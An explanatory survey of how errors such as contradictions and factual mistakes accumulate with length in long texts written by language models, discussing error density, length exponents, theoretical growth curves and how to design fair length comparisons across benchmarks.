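# How errors accumulate in long texts written by language models, and how to measure it

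## What is counted, and what it means for errors to grow with length

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write texts of tens of thousands of words, but texts that long tend to contain mistakes. In one generated story, a character named Dorian has blue eyes in the sixth paragraph, but in the seventeenth he and his twin stare at each other with "matching emerald eyes". This is one of several examples that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) give in *Lost in Stories* from ConStory-Bench, their set of 2,000 story prompts for testing whether models contradict themselves.

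Researchers who study error accumulation look at how the number of such mistakes grows with the length of the text. If a text ten times as long contains ten times as many errors, a novel is no worse per page than a short story, and an editor can plan for the work. If the number of errors grows faster than the length, the output is no longer worth correcting past some point. Readers can tell these cases apart only if they know what a study counted and what it divided that count by.

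### How a model writes

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the user's prompt and the prefix, which is everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again. When Dorian's story reached the twins' stare, "blue", "emerald" and "grey" were all possible next tokens. The mention of blue eyes eleven paragraphs earlier should have made "blue" more likely, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it. A plain language model keeps no separate list of characters and their eye colours.

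The procedure has no step for going back to change a word the software has picked, so the wrong colour becomes part of the prefix and influences everything after it. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of errors in language models, describes models that over-commit to an early mistake and keep writing in line with it, even when they can recognise it as a mistake.

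There are ways around this, though most are partial. An ordinary model can write out a corrected version, but *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that it has to produce the correction token by token, like any other text. Diffusion language models fill in a whole sequence over several passes, which ought to make revision easier. But according to *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025), the common mask-based type cannot change a token once it has filled it in, unless the designers add a step that blanks it out again. Software around the model can also let it revise earlier text. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) gave their story-writing system a tool that replaces an exact passage in an earlier chapter.

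### Contradictions, factual errors and unfaithfulness to a source

A contradiction, or consistency error, is a pair of passages in the same text that cannot both be true. In another example from *Lost in Stories*, a narrator lives beneath the ruins of a "forgotten opera house" and later describes a night when the opera house was full of life. The benchmark's checker reported a contradiction, but both passages can be true if that night came before the building fell into ruin. ConStory-Bench sorts errors into 19 subtypes, and a few, such as shifts of tone and dropped plot threads, do not involve two incompatible statements, so its counts cover somewhat more than contradictions in the strict sense.

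A factual error is a statement that is false or unsupported when checked against something outside the text, either the world at large or a document the user supplied. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that contradicts world knowledge by naming Urraca of Castile as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal, whose mother was Dulce of Barcelona. In the same survey, a model asked to summarise a user's passage about a friend called Hill wrote about a friend called Lucas. An answer can be unfaithful to a document even if it is true. The survey also describes a model that read several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and then named the Japanese temple to which Jobs's mentor had returned, though the paragraphs never mentioned a temple.

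The names vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues use the terms context-conflicting, fact-conflicting and input-conflicting hallucinations, and *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) follows the same scheme. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, has only two classes, factuality and faithfulness, and counts conflicts with the model's own earlier text as faithfulness errors. A "faithfulness" score can therefore include such contradictions in one paper but not in another.

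Each kind of error needs its own check. A reader can find contradictions from the text alone, but has to check all of it, because the two conflicting passages may be far apart and each may look fine on its own. Some contradictions can only be found with arithmetic. In another ConStory-Bench story, a box of donated books is dated 1983, but a character remembers her grandmother giving the books away during her middle-school years, which were in the late 1970s.

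Factual errors about the world can be checked one statement at a time. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) split each answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. They compare every fact with a Wikipedia page, then check those the page does not support with a Google search. Facts that neither source supports count as errors. Their main measure is factual precision, the share of a text's atomic facts that pass. The work grows only with the number of facts, because the facts don't have to be compared with one another. However, a fact counted as an error may be true but too obscure for the sources consulted.

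The checker tests for unfaithfulness by comparing each claim with the document that is supposed to support it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) does this for AI-written research reports, checking every claim against the source cited for it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) scores such reports on two measures: the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, and the share of all claims that outside evidence can verify. A report can score well on one and badly on the other, for instance if it cites the wrong sources for true statements.

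These kinds of error are best counted separately. Dorian is fictional, so his eye colour can't be checked against real-world facts, and a biography that gives Afonso II the same wrong mother on every page would pass a consistency check. The kinds may also grow differently with length, so a curve measured for one cannot be assumed to hold for the others.

### Count, density and marginal rate

The error count is the number of errors in one text. It can be badly misleading when comparing writers whose texts differ in length. In the ConStory-Bench results, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged about 9,050 words and GPT-4o's 1,241. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore use error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words, which they call Consistency Error Density (CED). GPT-5's CED is 0.113 and GPT-4o's is 0.711.

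Any ambiguity in the count also affects the density. Wan and Chen report both an instance count, which includes every contradiction found, and a subtype count, which records how many of the 19 subtypes occurred at least once. If five characters change eye colour, the instance count goes up by five and the subtype count by one. The subtype count can never exceed 19, so a density based on it must eventually fall as the text grows, even if the writing gets steadily worse.

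A published count also includes only the errors that somebody found. In most of this work a language model, called the judge, reads the text and reports its errors, and judges differ enormously in how many they report. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write five stories of about 12,000 words each from open-ended ConStory-Bench prompts, and reported 1.3 errors per 10,000 words. Wan and Chen had the same model write stories of about 9,400 words from prompts of the same type, used a different judge with modified instructions, and reported 9.3, or 6.2 by subtype. The small sample in *ConWriter* hardly explains the gap, because at Wan and Chen's rates those five stories would have produced roughly 40 to 55 reports, and the *ConWriter* judge made about eight. An absolute error density therefore means little unless we know which judge produced it. A growth curve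 can still have the right shape when the judge misses most errors, provided that it misses the same share at every length.

Another limitation of density is that it averages over the whole text, so it responds slowly when the error rate changes. If a text has 4 errors in its first 10,000 words and 8 in its next 10,000, its density is 6 errors per 10,000 words, although by then the model is making 8 per 10,000. That second figure is the marginal error rate, the expected number of new errors in the next stretch of text, given how much the model has already written. Wan and Chen measure something close to it. Their judge reads the entire story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages falls in roughly the last 10,000 words.

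Any marginal rate for contradictions needs a rule for where to count an error that involves two passages. Their rule, which Li, Guo and colleagues also use, treats the earlier passage as established and the later one as the mistake, so the error about Dorian's eyes counts in paragraph 17. An opening sentence can contain a factual error, but it has no earlier text to contradict. The marginal rate of contradictions therefore has to start near zero, and some early rise is built into the definition.

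### Three invented writers

The table shows three invented writers, each of whom makes 2 errors in a 2,500-word text. Text length quadruples from one column to the next.

| Writer | Errors in 2,500 words | Errors in 10,000 words | Errors in 40,000 words | Density at the three lengths | New errors per 10,000 words, between 10,000 and 40,000 | Length exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 8 | 32 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 1 |
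| Worsening | 2 | 16 | 128 | 8, 16, 32 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Improving | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8, 4, 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In every row, the error count is proportional to length raised to a power *b*, the length exponent. For any two columns, *b* is the logarithm of the factor by which errors grow divided by the logarithm of the factor by which length grows. The worsening writer makes eight times as many errors when the text is four times as long, so *b* = log 8 / log 4 = 1.5. Errors grow in proportion to length when *b* is 1, faster when it is above 1, and more slowly when it is below 1.

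The other two measures follow from it. Density is proportional to length to the power *b* − 1, so it stays flat when *b* is 1. The marginal rate is the derivative of the power law, which equals *b* times the density at the same length. At 40,000 words, the worsening writer has a density of 32 errors per 10,000 words and is adding new ones at a rate of 48 per 10,000 words. Real texts may not follow a single power law, in which case *b* only summarises how errors grow over the range of lengths in the data.

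All three writers make more errors in longer texts, even the one who improves. This increase therefore cannot show whether a model gets worse as it writes, though papers on long-form generation often present it as a sign of deterioration. The steady writer is as likely to make an error on the last page as on the first, and makes more errors in longer texts only because they have more pages.

*ConWriter* states in its introduction that consistency errors become more severe as a story grows. Li, Yang and colleagues gave three models the same prompts with minimum lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. When the models wrote without extra help, the mean error density was 0.41, 0.44 and 0.36. This matches or nearly matches the steady writer's pattern, and an appendix describes density as "not strictly monotonic" in length. However, there are too few data to distinguish a flat curve from a gently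 rising one. Each model wrote only 20 stories per length, and the densities for one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, correspond to totals of about zero, three and two errors across the 20 stories at each length.

A higher error density in longer texts may not mean that quality declines during the writing, because the comparison is between different texts. A model asked for 500 words about a person may plan a different answer from the start than one asked for 100, and may include riskier details throughout. Testing for a decline during the writing requires comparing earlier and later parts of the same text. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) does this for prompts that ask for several facts at once. Accuracy declined from the first fact requested to the last, and a run of wrong answers made the next answer less likely to be correct. Position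 alone doesn't explain a decline, since the end of a biography, for example, may cover more obscure matters than its opening.

### The lengths that the evidence covers

Most studies of factual errors examine short answers. Zhao and colleagues asked for 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, which is the typical range. Studies of contradictions in stories mostly reach about 10,000 words. The ConStory-Bench prompts request 8,000 to 10,000 words, although many models write far less, and *ConWriter* sets a minimum of 12,000. In a 2026 study, Wan and Chen compare stories of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 words, the last being the length of a full novel.

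The ranges hardly overlap, so results about 500-word biographies and 50,000-word novels differ in length, kind of error and kind of text all at once. The longest stories are also written differently. Wan and Chen's system writes a novel chapter by chapter, and its prompt for each new chapter contains an outline and a compact record of characters and events, but none of the earlier prose unless the model retrieves it. An error curve that runs to 100,000 words therefore describes a model together with its note-keeping software. The curve might be quite different for a model that writes 100,000 words in one unbroken run, with the whole story in its prefix.

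## Which growth curves to expect, and the assumptions behind each

For the steady writer in the table above, we assume that every stretch of text has the same small chance of containing an error, wherever that stretch appears. If that chance is *e* and the text has *n* stretches, the expected number of errors is *en*. Doubling the length therefore doubles the expected count, so the length exponent is 1. The errors don't need to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

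By contrast, the chance that a text has no errors falls exponentially with length if errors are independent. If each of *n* stretches has probability *e* of containing an error, the whole text is error-free with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*en*) when *e* is small. At a constant 8 errors per 10,000 words, about 13.5% of the steady writer's 2,500-word texts are free of errors. The share drops to about 1 in 3,000 at 10,000 words and about 1 in 80 trillion at 40,000 words.

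Independence does matter for this second calculation. Suppose half of the writer's 10,000-word texts are perfect and the other half average 16 errors. The share of perfect texts has changed, but the mean is still 8. So you can't calculate either the share of perfect texts or the average error count from the other alone.

### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun turned this formula into a well-known objection to language models. In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defined *e* as the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. On a slide, he called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Slides from a New York University seminar add the condition that errors are independent, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls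 auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, half of all answers have gone wrong after about 70 tokens. If *e* is 0.1%, this takes about 700 tokens. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that *e* is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

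Under LeCun's definition, exponential decline depends mainly on the first assumption. An answer is correct if no token ruins it, so its probability of being correct is exactly (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), where each *e* is the chance that the token at that position ruins an answer that was still fine. This formula holds for any writer, even if errors are not independent. The probability falls exponentially with length if the chances stay above some fixed positive level, but only as a power of the length if they shrink in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the token's position. If they shrink fast enough, the probability levels off above zero.

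Long texts without errors do become rare if the risk of error per token stays above some positive minimum, so that part of the argument is sound. This is serious for a proof or a program, where one wrong step can spoil the whole. Even there, the outlook is better than the word "doomed" suggests. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula to calculate that a model can complete ln *s* / ln *p* steps with a chance of success *s*, if each step succeeds with probability *p*. For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

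The formula assumes a constant error rate, so it does not imply that the rate rises with length. A long text can also be useful despite its errors. If an editor accepts anything with at most 10 errors per 10,000 words, and the steady writer makes 8 on average, independently of one another, about 82% of 10,000-word texts pass. At 40,000 words, the limit is 40 errors and the average is 32, and about 93% pass because the error rate varies less by chance in longer texts. Length therefore hurts if the reader needs a text without errors, but not necessarily if the reader can tolerate a certain number per 10,000 words.

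The growth curve also depends on whether the writer can recover from errors. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning to the track after leaving it. If a writer goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, it will be on track about 91% of the time in the long run. After a short initial rise in the error rate, errors then accumulate in proportion to length. Miranda suggests fitting this model to systems that have a checker, such as a program that verifies each step of a proof, but reports no fits. In a story, recovery does not remove earlier errors, so if Dorian's eyes are emerald in paragraph 17 and correctly blue again in paragraph 18, the text still contains the contradiction.

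### Whether every token carries a risk

Another reply is that most tokens are unlikely to be wrong. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) divide a text of *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, such as factual claims and references to earlier passages, and the rest, which grammar and the surrounding words largely determine. If the two groups have error rates *e*_key and *e*_non, the probability of a correct text is roughly (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ(1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. They expect *e*_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so that length affects reliability mainly through *k*. If *k* grows like the logarithm of the length, reliability falls as a power of the length. If *k* grows like the square root, reliability falls faster, but still more slowly than an exponential. If *k* stops growing, reliability levels off.

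Under the same assumptions, with *e*_non at zero, the expected error count is *k* times *e*_key. If *k* grows as the square root of length, the count has a length exponent of 0.5, like the improving writer's. If *k* stops growing, the exponent goes to zero.

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the text length, *n*, but their evidence does not show this. Their main evidence is a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, a share they describe as "small and stable". If the share is stable, *k* is proportional to *n*, and reliability still falls exponentially, only with a smaller exponent. A 10,000-token text would have 900 key tokens, and if each fails 1% of the time, the text comes out correct about once in 8,500 attempts. They defend the hypothesis by saying that even a book-length argument needs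 only a limited number of critical decisions. This may be true of some arguments, but a novel keeps introducing people, places and events, and Wan and Chen expect these to accumulate roughly linearly.

The model's assumption that the other tokens are safe is also fragile. If *e*_non settled at 1 in 10,000, those tokens would contribute about 9 errors in a text of 100,000 tokens. The 9% figure also covers only tokens that depend on distant context, and other tokens can be risky too. For example, a model can get the name of a king's mother wrong in the first sentence. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their decay curves are not fitted to data.

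Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an upper bound, falling exponentially with length, on the chance that an output stays within a fixed distance (the tolerance) of a reference text. Majumdar assumes that later text never undoes an earlier deviation, and that each token has a probability of at least ε of using up the whole tolerance by itself. The chance that an output of *L* tokens is acceptable is then at most γ·exp(−ε*L*), where γ is at most 1 and shrinks as earlier deviations add up.

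Majumdar argues that how fast γ shrinks depends on the kind of text, because tokens in code depend mostly on their neighbours, while tokens in poetry and fiction depend on tokens everywhere, so one early error can damage the whole text. The paper proves that γ falls at most exponentially for code and at least exponentially for poetry and fiction. However, Majumdar also remarks that γ can never fall faster than exponentially, so the result for code holds for poetry and fiction too, and the difference can only lie in constants that the paper does not estimate.

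Majumdar and Arbuzov and colleagues disagree about whether the risk of error per token has a floor above zero. Majumdar assumes it does, and the exponential curve follows almost directly. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that most tokens have no such floor. Neither tests the assumption. For long stories, a floor seems the safer assumption, at least per thousand words if not per token. But Majumdar's fixed tolerance for errors is a poor fit for long stories, because a single wrong word rarely makes a novel unacceptable. The theorem also doesn't cover an editor who allows a certain number of errors per chapter, since the total allowed then grows with the number of chapters.

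### Exposure bias

None of this makes errors grow faster than the text, but a mismatch between training and writing, called exposure bias, could. In basic training, a language model predicts the next token of a human-written text, and the prefix is always the human's, even if the model's last prediction was wrong. When the model writes, it has to continue its own prefix, including any mistakes. A self-driving car that has learned only from recordings of good driving has the same problem when it drifts towards the edge of the road, a situation the recordings never covered.

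*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) uses a bound from research on imitation learning. Let ε be the average error per token when the prefix is human, and *T* the number of tokens. The total error is then at least *T*ε and at most *T*²ε. The lower figure applies if mistakes don't affect later text. The upper figure comes from the case where every mistake spoils all the text after it. There are *T* places where a mistake can happen, each with chance ε, and each mistake spoils up to *T* tokens.

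This gives a length exponent between 1 and 2, but errors cannot keep growing with an exponent near 2. A text of *T* tokens has at most *T* wrong ones, so when ε is 0.1%, the bound is uninformative beyond 1,000 tokens. Once every new token is wrong, the number of errors grows only in proportion to length.

Arora and colleagues also measured the effect. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 50-token openings of Wikipedia articles up to 512 tokens, and compared its predictions with those of a version trained further on such articles, which stood in for a perfect writer. Their figures suggest that the total error grows more slowly than the near-quadratic rate they describe. Depending on how the software picked tokens, the model's total error was between 25% and 70% above the level without accumulation. If that excess grows linearly to 70% at 512 tokens, the exponent at that point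 is about 1.4, and with an excess of 25% it is 1.2. The errors here are differences between two models' probabilities, which may or may not appear in the text as false or contradictory statements.

In later theory, how errors grow depends on the model. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) attributes error amplification to imperfect learning, caused for example by the architecture or the training data, rather than to next-token prediction itself. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model is too limited to represent the text it learns from, next-token training can end up further from the target than the best model of that type, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to length. If the model is expressive enough, the guarantee does not worsen with length. These results concern the distance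 between two probability distributions over whole texts, so they do not give the exponent at which errors grow with length, but they do show that writing one token at a time does not necessarily lead to superlinear growth. Developers can also reduce the mismatch through reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, an approach that Sinha and colleagues trace back to 2015.

In a harsher version of the idea, each error raises the risk at every later step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) writes this as a recurrence in which the chance of failure at step *t* is a base rate *q* plus a coefficient *c* times the expected number of earlier failures. If *q* is constant, the marginal error rate is *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, which grows exponentially and therefore faster than any power law. For example, suppose a writer starts at 8 errors per 10,000 words, or 0.08 per 100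 words, and each error adds 0.01 to the chance of another in every later 100 words. The first 10,000 words then contain about 13.6 errors instead of 8. By about 25,000 words the formula predicts more than one error per 100 words, which is invalid because it treats the rate as a probability. The paper offers the recurrence as an intuition and does not fit *q* or *c*.

This result depends on each error having a permanent effect. If each error instead causes an average of half an additional error in the next few paragraphs and then has no further effect, the total doubles and the errors cluster, but the total still grows in proportion to length. Experiments in which models do worse after seeing their own mistakes therefore don't determine the growth exponent unless they also show how long the effect lasts. Factual errors may also become more frequent without earlier errors causing later ones,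 because the model runs out of facts it knows reliably (facts exhaustion).

### Counting the pairs that could clash

A contradiction involves two passages, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of passages. A text that establishes *n* facts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 facts and 44,850 for 300. If every pair were equally likely to conflict, tripling the number of facts would produce about nine times as many contradictions, so the length exponent would be 2. Factual errors involve one statement each, so their exponent would stay at 1. Wan and Chen make this argument informally, saying that each new passage of a novel must fit everything established before it, so the burden of staying consistent grows faster than the text.

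The work of checking every pair of claims for contradictions does grow with the square of the number of claims. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) counts 435 to 4,950 comparisons for a method that tests every pair among 30 to 100 claims. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on large collections of text, classifies finding contradictory medical claims as a task where the work grows with the square of the collection's size. In one example, the model has to find, among 56 claims, one reporting that smoking protects against a type of kidney cancer and another reporting that it increases the risk. But the number of errors in a text need not grow as fast as the number of comparisons needed to check it.

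Errors grow with the square of length only if the chance that two facts clash does not fall as the text grows. Most pairs of facts are unrelated. Dorian's eye colour can clash with another mention of his eyes, and perhaps with his twin's, but not with the date on a box of books. If each fact bears on only five others, however long the book, the number of relevant pairs grows in proportion to length, and the exponent is 1. For a novel that follows the same few characters for 100,000 words, the exponent is between 1 and 2, because the novel keeps returning to the same traits.

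The counting rule can also produce a quadratic curve by itself. Suppose a story mentions Dorian's eyes ten times and gets the colour wrong once, which makes nine clashing pairs. A story twice as long, with twenty mentions and the same wrong colour twice, has 36 clashing pairs, four times as many. Counting every pair therefore gives an exponent of 2 even though the writer's error rate is constant.

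There is a little evidence on which pairs of passages contradict each other. For ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues measured the distance between the passage that establishes a fact and the one that contradicts it, as a share of the story's length. The average was 31.0% for geographical contradictions and 29.7% for contradictions about absolute time, but only 4.7% for confusions of narrative perspective. If every pair of passages were equally likely to contradict each other, the average would be a third, the mean distance between two random points in a text. If errors instead occurred at a constant rate and each contradicted a random earlier passage, it would be a quarter. The perspective figure is far below both predictions. The other two lie between them, nearer to the first, but an average over stories of similar length cannot show which prediction is right.

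### Repetitive tasks and the accuracy cliff

The clearest data against a constant error rate come from tasks far simpler than writing a story. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks that repeat one operation *N* times. The models had to shift every letter of a string by one place in the alphabet, add two *N*-digit numbers, or multiply two strings of symbols from quantum physics, all without calculators or other tools. For each length, the researchers recorded the share of answers that were correct in every position, which they call the sequence accuracy rate (SAR).

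With a constant and independent error rate, this share would fall exponentially. Instead it stayed high for short strings and then dropped steeply around a characteristic length. Hou and colleagues describe the drop with the formula

SAR = exp(−β₀ · *N* · α^(*N* − 1)),

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α the factor by which the rate grows with each additional position. When α is 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary exponential. The fitted values run from 1.003 to 1.10, which looks harmless, but the factor compounds. With α at 1.01 and a SAR of 50% at 100 positions, the formula gives 81% at 50 positions and 2% at 200. An exponential through the same midpoint gives 71% and 25%.

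The length at which half the answers are correct ranged from 7 letters, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet, to 344 digits, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition. These lengths are far below the models' context limits, so a full context window does not explain the drop. The data ruled out the exponential in all 19 combinations of model and task, but did not single out the formula above. A curve of the form exp(−(*N*/*N*₀)^γ) fitted best in 14 cases, and Hou and colleagues' formula fitted best in three. The choice of curve hardly changed the estimated halfway lengths.

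Splitting the task tests the assumption that every position carries the same independent risk. If it did, solving the two halves of a string separately would gain nothing, because the two success rates multiply to give the original one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the physics task, the halfway point rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it often made mistakes when recombining correct parts.

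The cause of the cliff is still unknown. Hou and colleagues try to explain it with a model from the physics of magnets, in which every position can disturb every other. To a first approximation, −log SAR in this model has one term that grows with *N* and one that grows with *N*², much like constant risk plus pair-counting. They stress that they assumed the strength of the interactions rather than deriving it, and that the model no longer produces a cliff if the interactions weaken as *N* grows.

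For prose, the experiments give reason to be cautious about the constant-rate assumption and little more. Every position in them is a key token with one right answer, so they have none of the safe tokens that Arbuzov and colleagues rely on. *N* is the size of the whole task, and longer answers come with longer questions, so the results do not show that a model gets worse as it writes an answer. SAR records only whether an answer contains any error. If the errors were independent at each length, −log SAR would roughly equal the expected error count, and the fits would imply length exponents between about 1.2 and 3.2 at the halfway point. If the errors cluster, the count could grow quite differently. A story can be split into chapters, but unlike strings of letters, the chapters have to be consistent with one another.

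### Telling the curves apart

The exponents in the table refer to all errors in a text, including those that a judge misses. Several of the assumptions can hold at once, and the exponent may then change with length.

| Assumption | Predicted length exponent | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every stretch of text carries the same risk | 1 | Later stretches have a different error rate from earlier ones with similar content |
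| Only key decisions are risky, and they become rarer as the text grows | Below 1; 0.5 if their number grows with the square root of length | New names, dates and claims keep appearing at the same pace and remain equally risky |
| The model continues its own text less well than human text (exposure bias) | Between 1 and 2, returning to 1 in very long texts | The model makes equally many errors after its own prefix and after a human prefix of the same length and content |
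| Each error permanently raises the risk of further errors | Above 1 and rising with length | Correcting the errors in a prefix leaves the later error rate unchanged |
| All pairs of facts are equally likely to clash | 2 for contradictions, 1 for factual errors | The marginal rate of contradictions stays level while established facts accumulate |
| The risk at every position rises with the size of the whole task (sustained focus) | Above 1 and rising with length | Splitting a task into separate parts does not raise the share of perfect results, even when the model joins the parts without mistakes |

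## Producing texts of different lengths for a fair comparison

Measuring an error curve requires texts of different lengths that are otherwise as similar as possible. Researchers can give every prompt the same length instruction and sort the results by actual length, ask for several lengths from the same prompt, or compare the parts of one long text. Each method suits a different question, and choosing the wrong one can make a model with a constant error rate appear to get worse or better as the text gets longer.

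### Letting the length vary

Li, Guo and colleagues made their ConStory-Bench curves by grouping stories by length and averaging the error counts within each group. Their prompts all ask for about the same length, but the models write anything from a few hundred words upwards. This method needs no extra texts, and it shows how many errors readers can expect in a 3,000-word or an 8,000-word story by a given model. It doesn't show how many errors the model would have made if it had written more on the same prompt.

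One reason is that prompts differ in difficulty. ConStory-Bench includes both open-ended story requests and story openings to continue. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made 0.795 errors per 10,000 words on the open-ended prompts and 0.325 on the continuations. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all its 2,000-word stories were continuations, all its 8,000-word stories were open-ended, and length had no effect on error density. The longer stories would still contain almost ten times as many errors, and the length exponent would be about 1.6 instead of 1.

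Comparing texts written from the same prompt removes this bias. Because token choice is partly random, running a prompt several times produces texts of different lengths. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran each prompt of its benchmark, VOLTBench, five times. On a task with 100 sections, LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long outputs, averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of 45% of the average. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words, with a standard deviation of 34% of the average.

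However, these differences in length partly reflect how well the writing went. He and colleagues found that the most variable models mostly stopped early or got stuck in repetitive loops, rather than telling the story in different ways. Since such failures may make a text shorter or longer, length can't be treated simply as a cause of errors.

### Assigning lengths to the same prompt

If every prompt is used at every length, differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. Zhao and colleagues did this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, varying only the requested length, between 100 and 500 words. The software always picked the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness.

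This design measures the effect of asking for a longer text, including everything the model does differently in response. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, normally limits models to 3,000 words. Without the limit, GPT-6 Astra wrote three times as much and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562. The paper concludes that models have more relevant content than the limit allows, so the version with the limit also tests what they choose to include.

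A required length can also make a model write past the point where it would have stopped. Li, Yang and colleagues warn in *ConWriter* that this makes the task harder, because the model has to introduce more events and characters while staying consistent with the facts it has already established. Their error densities may therefore be higher than those of stories that the model ends without a length requirement.

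Other conditions may change along with the length. Wan and Chen used the same 100 prompts at every length up to 50,000 words, but only 50 of them at 100,000 words. Their planner divides the shortest stories into 10 chapters and the longest into 40, so the average chapter grows from about 1,000 to 2,500 words. It also writes a detailed synopsis and an outline of the acts, but only for stories longer than 10,000 words. A difference between the 10,000-word and 20,000-word stories may therefore come partly from the planning. Comparisons with the 100,000-word novels are fairest when they use only the 50 prompts that appear at every length.

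### How badly models miss the requested length

The ConStory-Bench prompts ask for at least 8,000 words, but GPT-5 passed that length in only 66.4% of its stories, and GPT-4o never passed 3,000. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed 8,000 words in 5 of 2,000 stories. At its average error density, five stories of 9,000 words would contain two or three errors in total, so the part of its curve above 8,000 words depends mostly on chance. Qwen3-32B wrote 93.6% of its stories at between 5,000 and 8,000 words and none longer. Either an output limit or a strong tendency to write stories of that length would produce this pattern.

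Newer models still miss their targets. When Wan and Chen asked for 10,000-word stories in a single response, 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts and 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's fell within 20% of the target. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gave eight models upper limits of 50 to 1,000 words. Under the 1,000-word limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 881 words and Grok 4 averaged 280. Both averages are within the limit, but plotting the two models' errors at "1,000 words" would compare texts that differ threefold in length.

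*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the widest survey of length control, tested 26 models with targets from 16 to 8,192 words. Its score depends on *d*, the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. For exact targets, a text scores 100·exp(5*d*) if it is too short and 100·exp(−2*d*) if it is too long. A text 10% too short therefore scores about 61, the same as one 25% too long.

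On exact targets, 23 of the 26 models had average scores below 60, and none consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, the models stopped early or refused the task in more than 10% of cases on average. When the researchers asked for a word count at the end of each text, models tended to overestimate the length of long texts that fell short of the target. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the instruction even when its text had a different length. A program therefore has to count the words, using the same rule for every model.

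A small spread in length doesn't show that a model can follow the length instruction. In VOLTBench's 100-section task, the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output varied by only 1.9%, but it averaged 176 words. He et al. use the term "pseudo-stability" for a similar case, in which a model consistently stopped at roughly 900 words despite a far higher target. Some models also wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one, so checking only the ending would not reveal that the middle was missing.

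### Discarding texts of the wrong length

One remedy is to discard texts of the wrong length and generate new ones. Wan and Chen accept a story written in a single response only if its length is within 20% of the target, and they apply the same rule to each chapter when a system writes chapter by chapter. This makes the lengths comparable, but the accepted texts may not be typical of what the model writes.

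Selecting texts that reach their target length biases the error curve when whatever makes a text miss the target also affects its errors. Suppose half of a model's attempts have 6 errors per 10,000 words and the other half have 10, so the true average is 8 at every length. If every attempt passes the length check at 10,000 words but only the better ones reach 40,000, the measured density falls from 8 to 6, and the measured exponent is 0.79 instead of 1. If mainly rambling attempts reach the target, the bias runs in the opposite direction.

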